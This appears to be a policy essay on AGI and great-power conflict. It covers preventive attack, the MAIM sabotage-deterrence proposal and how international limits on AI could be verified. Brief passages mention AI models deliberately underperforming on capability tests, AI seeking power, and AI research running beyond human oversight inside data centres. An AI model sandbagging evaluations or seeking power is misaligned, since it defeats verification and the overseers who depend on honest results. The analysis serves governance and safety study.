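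The obvious way for a state to reassure its rival would be a public promise. Voters usually punish leaders who break public promises, and other countries trust them less. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. A state that dominated the world would also have little need to care about its reputation. A penalty that looks large today may therefore look trivial to a government that has AGI. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

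They also describe a "type shift" problem, in which intentions change. A president who sincerely meant to keep the promise might lose the next election or become more ambitious once domination was within reach. No official has ever held that kind of power, so foreign governments have no record to judge by and may assume the worst.

The American government could try to prove its good intentions by making a sacrifice. This works when a restrained government would give up more than an aggressive one, but here the aggressive one would probably give up more. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a restrained government and 100 to an aggressive one, because the aggressive one could go on to dominate its rivals. The aggressive government would then make any sacrifice that the restrained one would make, so a sacrifice would not show rivals which kind of government they faced.

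A deposit is more promising because it gives a government more to gain by keeping its word. The United States could place assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its promise. But the assets would have to be worth more than domination, and governments have little experience with such arrangements.

The most ambitious idea is to build AI systems that refuse to help anyone dominate another country. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably. A rival would also need to know that there was no secret system without this restriction, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States. Even an AI that always refused such requests could make a scientific discovery that people later turned into a weapon, or help build a successor that did not refuse them.

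These obstacles are severe if a rival is already certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, but Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less certain. China's leaders might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would want to use it to dominate them.

These doubts make a large difference in the example above. Suppose Chinese leaders value being trampled at −5 a year and any other future at 0.5. If they think each of the three steps has a 75 per cent chance, given the ones before it, they put the chance of being trampled at 42 per cent. The future is then worth −1.82 a year to them, just bad enough to justify an attack. If American reassurance lowered their estimate of the last step to 60 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 34 per cent and the future would be worth −1.36. They would then no longer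 have a reason to attack, even though they would still be far from trusting Washington.

The arguments above assume that the American government would control AGI, although private companies are building it. Patell and Guest expect rivals to ignore the distinction between the two. They cite research showing that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might instead doubt Washington's ability to control a company's AGI. That doubt could make them less afraid of American domination, though perhaps more afraid of an accident.

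### How likely an attack is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply the study of preventive war to AGI. They start from the political question of what leaders would do if progress towards AGI continues. Both this paper and a later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that an attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly.

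The newsletter Import AI describes a framework with four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these changes to come quickly and the lead of the first state to build AGI to last.

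The simple model above covers the first and third variables, but it assumes that an attack would stop the rival permanently. An attack on data centres would probably only delay the rival. Suppose everything in dispute is worth 1 a year, and a state holds half of it but expects to lose that half from next year. The state is considering a limited attack with a 5 per cent risk of causing a nuclear war, which would mean a loss of 2 a year. If each year counts for 90 per cent of the year before, the total loss from war is 20, and a 5 per cent risk of war is an expected loss of 1. Delaying the rival by one year would save the attacker only 0.45, so the attack would not be worth the risk. A three-year delay would save about 1.2, which is more than the expected loss.

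If the same state expected to be trampled, at −5 a year, a one-year delay would spare it a loss of about 5. Leaders who believed this could therefore justify an attack even if they expected it to do little lasting damage. Mueller similarly argues that if hacking a laboratory costs almost nothing and carries little risk, a government has little reason not to try, even if it will probably fail.

The fourth variable matters because a leader who thinks war is coming anyway has less to lose by starting it. If China's leaders already expected a war with the United States within ten years, they would compare attacking now with fighting later against an enemy that had AGI. If they thought the two countries could remain at peace, they would compare attacking with staying at peace.

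A state that has AGI no longer has to guess whether it is possible, and its new weapons might make an attack look less dangerous. This could help explain the finding about monopolies, even though the state that is behind has more to fear. Suppose a monopolist has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war now. If it waits, it can have everything in dispute this year but only half once its rival catches up, so peace is worth 0.55. If the only harm from war is a possible nuclear exchange, counted as a loss of 2, the monopolist should attack when it thinks the chance of an exchange is below 17.5 per cent. In the earlier example, the state whose chance of winning was about to fall to 10 per cent should attack when it thinks this risk is below 20 per cent. The two thresholds are similar, but only the monopolist would have an AGI that might help it to disarm its enemy, or persuade its leaders that it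 could.

Hendrycks and colleagues think attacks are much more likely. They expect rivals to respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and believe this is already the situation today. As IAPS restates their argument, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, and will launch cyberattacks on its data centres or even bomb their power supplies. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Burdette and Demelash at the low extreme.

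Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an attack. A government could secretly corrupt a rival's training run without starting a war, so sabotage could be common while wars over AGI remained rare. Most of the rest is about what leaders will believe. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that great powers will see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival. Burdette and Demelash treat that belief as one condition among several, and in their framework the risk rises sharply if leaders hold it. Neither side can cite a government that has faced the choice. Calling the risk "low" is also imprecise, because even a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war would be both low and alarming.

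China might not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could be a "fast follower", letting American companies make the expensive discoveries and then using them more effectively. It would then want the leading American laboratories intact so that it could steal from them. This strategy makes little sense to anyone who expects the first AGI to bring permanent dominance, but it suits a government that sees AI mainly as an industrial technology.

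### Two attacks that did not happen

Governments faced a similar choice when rivals were close to building nuclear weapons. In the years after 1945, the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the United States should use its monopoly on the atomic bomb to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic energy. He thought the West should be prepared to go to war if Moscow refused, though he expected Moscow to give in. His reasoning relied on the commitment problem, since a war against an enemy without the bomb looked less terrible than a later war in which both sides had it.

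The American government never made this threat. One reason is that its atomic monopoly gave it only a limited advantage. The United States had about 13 atomic bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, and the Soviet army might have responded to an attack by overrunning western Europe. In April 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, the policy paper NSC-68 rejected preventive war. It argued that an attack would probably not force the Soviet government to surrender, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

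The United States came closer to acting against China. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would take action against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson later found from declassified documents that American officials had considered options including air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. In September 1964 President Johnson and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

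Burdette and Demelash's variables help explain this decision. A State Department study had concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not greatly change the balance of power, because China would still be far too weak to use them first. An attack might only have delayed the programme, and could have led to a wider war in Asia. It might also have hit the wrong target, because American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. Destroying the reactor they suspected of making the plutonium would not have stopped the test.

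Neither the Soviet Union nor China could have retaliated with nuclear weapons at the time, and the United States still did not attack. Attacking a nuclear-armed country's AI projects would be far more dangerous. But no American president thought in 1964 that the bomb would let China rule the United States. If leaders believed that about a rival's AGI, the precedent would be a much weaker reason to expect restraint.

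These two cases also cannot show how often leaders choose restraint, because other governments did attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Both attacks were small, and neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. In Mueller's more worrying example, Japan attacked the United States, a much stronger country, in 1941 because its leaders thought their position would only get worse if they waited. Mueller finds it plausible that Chinese leaders could feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

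### Whether leaders would know when to act

Leaders will order a preventive attack only if they are convinced of the danger, and the history of nuclear weapons suggests that they may not be convinced early enough for an attack to work. In July 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. In August 1964 analysts judged that China would probably not test a bomb before the end of the year, but it tested one in October. An error of a few months did not matter much in 1964, but a country's whole lead in AGI could be that short.

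In those cases, analysts at least knew what they were looking for, but software that speeds up AI research might look like an ordinary product from outside. Mueller thinks that outsiders will find it hard to follow progress towards AGI with any precision. He also assumes that economies and armed forces will need more than a few years to absorb AGI after it appears. If he is right, a rival could see what AGI did before having to decide whether to attack. If an intelligence explosion came first, the rival might have to act on predictions.

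RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* points out that this uncertainty could make the pressure to attack especially strong, because leaders could imagine almost any threat, or could discourage them from taking a great risk when they did not know how large or how close the danger was. Most leaders have good reasons to put off a decision that could start a nuclear war, so delay seems more likely in normal times. But during a crisis, a leader who already expected the worst might read the same evidence differently.

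Leaders could also attack too soon. AI companies have commercial reasons to announce that they are close to a breakthrough, and a foreign government might believe them. An attack on a project that was years from AGI would carry all the risks of war, and would probably convince the victim that it needed AGI for its own defence.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, asks whether it is better to tell policymakers how powerful AI could become or mostly to avoid the subject, since leaders who believe in powerful AI are the most likely to attack. Avoiding the subject is a poor solution, because leaders who first learned of the danger during a crisis would have less time to check whether it was real and fewer ways to respond. To reduce the risk of an attack, advisers who tell a president that AGI might bring decisive power should explain just as clearly why many strategists think a nuclear arsenal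 would survive it.

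## Deterring AGI projects by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They think governments could use the temptation to attack rivals' AGI projects to create stability, because if every great power expected its own bid to fail, none would have much reason to make one. Critics doubt that a government would know when to act, or that sabotage would achieve enough.

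### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks and colleagues treat a bid for superintelligence as a danger to other states, whatever the developer intends, because it could threaten them either if it succeeds or if the developer loses control of the AI.

The clearest trigger that Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. They distinguish this from today's use of AI to assist researchers. They consider a recursion the most plausible route to dominance, and also a plausible way to lose control. The original paper also lists dangerous abilities, including expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattack.

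A government would begin by spying on its rivals. It could then secretly interfere with a rival's project, launch open cyberattacks on it, or bomb data centres and their power supplies. As a last resort it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the milder measures would give the rival several chances to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to discuss which projects they would not tolerate, to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to let rivals check how the data centres are being used.

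They present this as both a description of the world and a policy. They think great powers are already close to this situation, because the largest AI projects are easy to find and damage, and rivals would have strong reasons to do so. They also think governments should keep it that way. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper blurs the two claims, and a defender of MAIM who replied beneath their article agreed that it could have been clearer. The distinction matters to Washington because adopting MAIM might give rivals the idea of sabotage if they would not otherwise have considered it. If they would sabotage an American bid for superintelligence whatever Washington said, Washington could only try to make the process safer.

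### The comparison with MAD

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), a state lets its rival keep its missiles and threatens to retaliate if the rival fires them. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), it threatens to stop the rival's AI project before the project succeeds. This is mainly deterrence by denial, though the later steps of escalation add punishment. Supporters of MAIM think the threat has to come early because of the power superintelligence would give a state. If the first state to build AGI would dominate the others completely, as Tan assumes, nobody could retaliate against it afterwards.

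| Condition | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A clear forbidden act | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance, perhaps by automating AI research |
| Reliable observation | Satellites and radars detect missiles, with some false alarms | Spies and satellites can find data centres but may not learn what is running inside |
| Ability to act in time | Surviving forces can retaliate later | Sabotage has to work before the project succeeds |
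| A credible threat | The state making the threat has already suffered a nuclear attack | The state making the threat would have to attack first |
| Lasting effect | Destroyed cities | Probably a delay |
| Assurance to those who comply | A state that does not attack can expect to be left alone | A state may be unable to prove that it has stopped |

Mazarr says that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could launch a successful first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the comparison with MAD was only a teaching aid, and that the case for MAIM rests on features of AI. They say a better parallel is the American effort to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

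This answers two objections that Wildeford and Delaney raise: that a state might not know who had attacked it with AI, and that its ability to retaliate might not survive. A saboteur knows whose data centre it is attacking and does not have to survive a first strike. But without the comparison with MAD, supporters of MAIM can no longer point to the decades in which MAD coincided with peace between the superpowers. Iran is not a reassuring substitute, because it has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

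Hendrycks and Khoja add that fear of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can tell who would be responsible. That is plausible, but they also want early sabotage to warn a rival that it has gone too far, and a warning is hard to understand if nobody knows who sent it. The victim might blame the wrong country or suspect its own engineers.

### Knowing when to act

AI research has no single event, like a missile launch, that would give a foreign government an obvious reason to attack. If AI does half of a laboratory's research this year and a little more each month, no one month stands out. Even when AI can do all the research, the laboratory could keep a few people to approve its work and claim that the research is not fully autonomous. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) calls such gradual progress "salami slicing" in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025),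 which tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. He adds that a company can get closer to automated research without aiming for it, because a model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too. Developers often cannot predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can improve it considerably after training.

Threats can work without a precise line, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS, makes a similar point about Russia, which has to guess what would make a NATO country shoot down its aircraft. These examples are a weaker answer to the problem of salami slicing, because both sides can see a blackout or an intruding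 aircraft. When a change is gradual and hidden, a vague threat gives a rival little idea of when to stop.

Even a well-chosen red line is useless if states cannot tell when a rival has crossed it. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres may be poor measures of progress, because new algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that had required far less infrastructure than leading American ones. AI development is also spread across many laboratories, and a government that feared sabotage would have good reason to hide its progress and spread false information about it. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud computing service, and the US government mistakes this for a push towards superintelligence.

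Such mistakes could be common even if intelligence agencies were good at their work. Suppose that 10 of 200 large AI projects are bids for superintelligence, and that an agency identifies 90 per cent of the bids but mistakes 10 per cent of the other projects for bids. It would raise 9 correct alarms and 19 false ones, so a government that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about two thirds of the time.

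Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility is a danger of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. A frightened government could make the same mistake without the doctrine, but the reply does not show that MAIM would make such mistakes rarer. Whether it would depends on the inspections and other transparency measures that Hendrycks and colleagues hope to obtain. MIRI finds this reasoning circular because a government needs to see its rival's projects before it can credibly threaten them, but needs the threat to make the rival open them to inspection.

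Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, so a capable state could learn a good deal about a rival's project through espionage. But companies need better security to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing their models, and each improvement would make MAIM harder to operate. A government might not object to espionage that only monitored its progress, but the same spies could steal the technology.

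The other difficulty is that sabotage might come too late. Suppose a government needs two months to notice a recursion, two to confirm it and decide what to do, and one to sabotage it effectively. If the recursion takes six months to produce superintelligence, the government has a month to spare. If it takes three, the rival will have superintelligence before the government has decided what to do. Abecassis fears that a recursion could be too fast to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If those projections are right, Hendrycks and Khoja have answered the objection, but nobody has yet observed a full recursion.

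Governments could act earlier, and Hendrycks and Khoja accept that they might need to. Abecassis would draw the line at producing advanced chips, or at gathering enough of them in data centres to train the most capable models. Both are much easier to observe than a recursion. But such a line would also forbid much useful AI, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hoped to stop only destabilising projects.

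### Making the threat believable

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND published an early critique of MAIM in 2025. As Mazarr recounts, they did not find the threat credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. They warned that the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

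According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. It also depends on fragile supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. If the leading project used only a few sites, a saboteur might need to damage only those, rather than hundreds of targets. This largely answers the objection about ability, at least while AI development remains so concentrated.

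A government may be unwilling to carry out a threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney recall that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Missile strikes would be even more dangerous than cyberattacks. Delaney notes in his paper for IAPS that China apparently has no long-range missiles that the United States would know were conventionally armed.

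The most believable threats are the least likely to stop a determined rival. China could plausibly threaten to interfere secretly with an American AI project, but the project might recover quickly. Bombing its data centres would do more damage, but it is hard to believe that one nuclear power would do this to another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI might also help companies repair their software, making cyberattacks much less effective. Missile strikes would then be the only option for a government that still wanted to stop its rival.

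Rehman and his co-authors call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say the same of a bid for total dominance and regard sabotage as self-defence. Even if they are right, the danger of war depends on how the victim sees the attack. Most governments today would consider training an AI system normal and bombing a data centre outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. But MAD became accepted only after people had seen what nuclear weapons could do.

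MAIM requires governments to share an unusual pair of beliefs: that superintelligence could bring dominance or disaster, and that their rivals think so too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM works only if the main participants already believe in it. A government that did not understand MAIM could cross a rival's line without knowing the line existed.

### What sabotage would achieve

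Rehman and his co-authors also argued that a credible threat of sabotage might fail to deter. A state that gives up its AI project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged the project, so it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government and the project costs another 10 to finish. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of stopping it, the government can expect a return of 20 for spending 10, so it should continue. Sabotage alone would have to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time to make stopping the better choice. If the rivals also impose a punishment equivalent to a loss of 20, the government expects to lose 10 overall and should stop. In MIRI's analysis, Abecassis likewise concludes that denial alone would probably be too weak, so MAIM would come to rely on broader punishment, which is more likely to escalate.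 He allows that risk-averse leaders might give up sooner than this arithmetic implies.

His doubts about denial come partly from experience. Developers monitor a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier version. Even the Stuxnet malware probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other, but both countries' projects continued at a slower pace.

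Mutual sabotage might delay superintelligence without changing which country is ahead. Suppose the United States is 12 months from superintelligence and China is 18. If China delays the American project by nine months, China will get there first. If the United States then delays the Chinese project by nine months, the two countries are 21 and 27 months away. Everyone has nine more months to prepare, but the United States still leads by six months.

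Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even against a rival that refuses to stop. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and it might choose safer methods than a recursion to avoid provoking an attack. If it ignored repeated warnings, other states would learn that its intentions were hostile. This is a fair defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but in making it they concede that the threat may not deter. Protection also isn't good evidence of hostility, since companies have to guard against ordinary thieves.

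Any delay would also be temporary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that sabotaging data centres does not stop progress in chips and algorithms, so developers may eventually reach the same abilities without large, vulnerable sites. Hendrycks and Khoja largely agree, as they want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with better ways to check on one another.

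### Whether a state could safely comply

A state that gave up its bid for superintelligence might still face sabotage. It would keep running large data centres for its businesses and armed forces. Its rival might not believe it had stopped, or might continue the sabotage to gain a commercial advantage. The rival might also keep developing superintelligence itself.

Delaney thinks a Chinese government worried enough to attack American projects would probably accept limits on its own projects. That would make it easier for Washington to agree to slow down. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed presenting MAIM as a policy for the United States, is less likely to reassure Beijing. It describes MAIM as a framework for maintaining strategic advantage, and calls on Washington to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks and to make clear that it will retaliate against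 foreign projects that are destabilising. China would have little reason to accept an arrangement that stopped its own projects and kept it permanently behind.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney is one of the few writers to put numbers on the argument. In his paper for IAPS, he assumes that the United States is ahead and breaks MAIM into three claims, each conditional on the earlier ones.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
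|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70 per cent |
| China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60 per cent |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60 per cent |

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent, which Delaney treats as the chance that MAIM will slow AI development by at least six months. But his second claim already includes a delay of that length, so by his own figures the chance of such a delay is about 42 per cent. The 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down. The calculation also leaves out the best outcome for supporters of MAIM, in which the United States expects to be attacked and never makes a bid for superintelligence. Delaney mentions this possibility, but it would make his second claim false, because China would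 not have needed to act.

Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that the methods behind today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so an American breakthrough could take them by surprise. A very fast breakthrough would leave China no time to respond, while a slow one might let it keep up without sabotage. MAIM matters most when a breakthrough takes months or years. He also thinks attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish to Beijing if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

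Delaney expects Washington to back down mainly because American voters, once China had attacked, would probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. Yet politicians might reject a compromise because it looked weak. Wildeford and Delaney describe another strategy, in which the United States would protect and conceal its AI projects and promise massive retaliation against anyone who attacked them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear agreement about what would provoke an attack.

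### Effects on control of AI

If MAIM slowed every leading project, researchers would have more time to learn how to control advanced AI. The threat might be especially helpful against a recursion, in which AI systems would design their successors with very little human oversight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments could use the time to prepare laws and institutions, provided the threats did not ruin their cooperation.

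The same threats would encourage developers to hide their work. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let outside investigators read its agents' transcripts. A government project that feared foreign saboteurs would have good reason to refuse outside investigators, and fewer people could then notice that its AI was misbehaving. Spreading a project over many secret sites would protect it from bombs, but its managers would have more places to watch and more systems to switch off in an emergency.

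Mazarr warns that a state which reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might be able to prevent the attack. If its leaders found a safety problem before then, they would have to choose between pausing to fix it, while the project was still vulnerable, and hurrying on until nobody could stop them. MAIM might therefore slow AI development for years and then speed it up at the most dangerous stage.

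Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that an AI built by a state to watch a powerful rival and resist its attacks might learn to seek power, and that its designers might encourage this. States would probably want AI that favoured their own interests in any case, so it is unclear how much MAIM would add to this risk. Sabotage could also make an AI less trustworthy. Delaney suggests that China might tamper with an American system, or just claim to have done so, to stop the United States from relying on it. Developers who later saw the system behave strangely would have to work out whether foreign tampering or their own training had caused it.

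Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether deterrence would increase or reduce the risk from misaligned AI. The effect depends largely on how open the projects remain. Suppose MAIM raises the chance of keeping control from 80 to 85 per cent but adds a 2 per cent chance of nuclear war. MAIM is then worth having if nuclear war would be less than two and a half times as bad as losing control. If secrecy reduces the improvement to one percentage point, nuclear war would have to be less than half as bad as losing control.

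The practical recommendations also conflict. Delaney writes that someone who favours MAIM should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of security, because foreign governments need to see what they are doing. Someone who thinks racing is safer would want data centres to be as hard to attack as possible.

### More than two states

Most of this debate is about the United States and China, but Russia may have a stronger motive for sabotage than either. China can hope to catch up with American AI, while IAPS thinks Russia cannot compete without sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Even if the United States and China agreed to develop superintelligence slowly together, Russia might fear them both.

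An American ally would have less reason to fear conquest, but it would still be in danger if the United States lost control of an AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies to be gravely concerned about a recursion. Allies might press Washington to stop, but they would be much less likely than Russia to attack.

Additional states would make a secret bid for dominance harder, because each could watch for one and try to stop it. They would also make mistaken attacks more likely. If two states each have a 5 per cent chance in a given year of wrongly attacking a harmless project, and their errors are unrelated, the chance of at least one such attack is about 10 per cent, and with five states it is about 23 per cent. The victim of anonymous sabotage would also have more suspects.

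### Signs from governments

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have adopted MAIM. Mazarr wrote in early 2026 that neither side seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed that the United States was ahead and could stay there. Chinese experts, according to most reports, did not think China was approaching a profound disadvantage. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues quoted President Trump's claim that the United States leads everyone in AI "and will continue to do so". A government committed to MAIM would have to accept that rivals could stop its own bid for dominance.

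Some of the advice that Washington receives conflicts with deterrence by sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues want the leading AI projects to stay vulnerable, but the resilience that Frelinger and Mueller favour would make sabotage less effective, and Mazarr wants the two countries to promise not to attack each other's projects.

If MAIM already described relations between the great powers, there should be some sign of it. MIRI asked in 2025 why nobody had observed threats or sabotage intended to stop AI progress, apart from export controls. Superintelligence may still seem too distant to justify them, or the sabotage may be secret. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and military cyber units need little reason to spy on a rival's data centres and prepare attacks on them. But secret preparations would not amount to MAIM, because a threat can only deter a rival that knows about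 it.

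## Verifying limits on AGI development

A government that limited its own AI would want proof that its rivals were doing the same. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who said in 2025 that he did not know whether to pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might carry on. To allow verification, the parties to an agreement might let inspectors and monitoring devices into their data centres, whereas a government planning sabotage has to spy on a rival that is trying to hide.

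### What an agreement could limit

Some limits are much easier to check than others, because they concern things that leave physical traces.

| Limit on | What an inspector could observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Factory output, deliveries, serial numbers and electricity use | Owners may hide chips they already have |
| Size of training runs | How long chips run, how much power they use and what data they exchange | Better methods need less computing |
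| Dangerous abilities | Results of tests on a declared model | The model may do badly on purpose, or its owner may secretly use another |
| Automated AI research | How much AI a laboratory runs, and what its staff say about their work | The work looks like ordinary programming |
| Military uses | Weapons, exercises and the computers behind them | An army can change the software after the inspection |

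Most proposals concentrate on chips and training runs, because training the most capable models takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. But the size of a training run is only a rough guide to how dangerous the resulting model will be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) warns that states could perfectly verify compliance with a technical rule and still not know whether the rule addressed the danger.

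A limit on training would also do little to stop automated AI research, because a laboratory could obey it and still run thousands of copies of an existing model as researchers. To prevent this, inspectors would have to monitor how people used AI as well as how they trained it, which would be much more intrusive.

### Counting the chips

A registry would record each AI chip's location from the factory to the data centre. This is practical for new chips because few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, only ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips as they left a handful of factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for the most advanced chips today.

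Chips that companies have already sold would be harder to find. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but the data centres it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the total. Most owners would probably declare their chips when their country joined an agreement, but a registry that was 99.9 per cent complete would still omit about 20,000 chips.

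Governments could look for the missing chips in electricity records and in satellite images, since large data centres have distinctive cooling equipment. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but they may miss smaller ones. A government hiding chips could also put them in a factory that already used a lot of power. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, 2026) considers whether a state could hide them under the sea, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them.

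### What a hidden site could do

Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of this. In 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million ≈ 10^26 operations.

If a country hides 10,000 of its 100,000 chips, the hidden chips would need 300 days to do the work that all 100,000 could do in 30. Inspectors would have most of a year to find them.

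That time shrinks as AI methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites an estimate that training an AI to a given level of ability takes a third as many operations each year as the year before. If this continues, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will need far fewer in a few years.

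| Years of progress | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 hidden chips | Hidden chips needed to finish in 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 300 days | 10,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 100 days | 3,300 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 33 days | 1,100 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 4 days | 120 |

At the start, the hidden site is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. A year later, a country willing to wait 300 days needs only a third as many chips, and satellites may miss them. After four years, the chips would fit in a small room. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. Another such advance would shorten the hidden project from 300 days to 42 without changing anything a satellite could see.

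Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focused mostly on stopping people from misusing chips that inspectors already monitored. They therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of an agreement do.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, which they hope would be largely independent. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, taps on the cables that connect them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

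A chip could keep its own record of the programs it ran. Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which protects data during processing and can prove which program is running. But a state may not trust chips that its rival designed. The University of Oxford study *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. New security features could also take years to reach most data centres, because manufacturers would have to build them into new chips.

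Harack and colleagues think that states could build separate monitoring devices much sooner, perhaps in several months. Cankaya and colleagues have designed one that would sit on the cables entering and leaving a data centre. It would convert each piece of data into a short code, called a hash, and send only the hash to the inspector, while the data centre's operator kept the data. The inspector could later choose some hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The operator could not substitute different data, because the hash would no longer match. A splitter in the optical fibre would also let the operator see everything the device sent to the inspector, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

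This is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden training run out of the data centre secretly, but it would not detect the run itself. That gap is serious if the fear is automated AI research, because a model that never left the building could still help design its successor there. The data centre would also need guards and cameras to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a disk.

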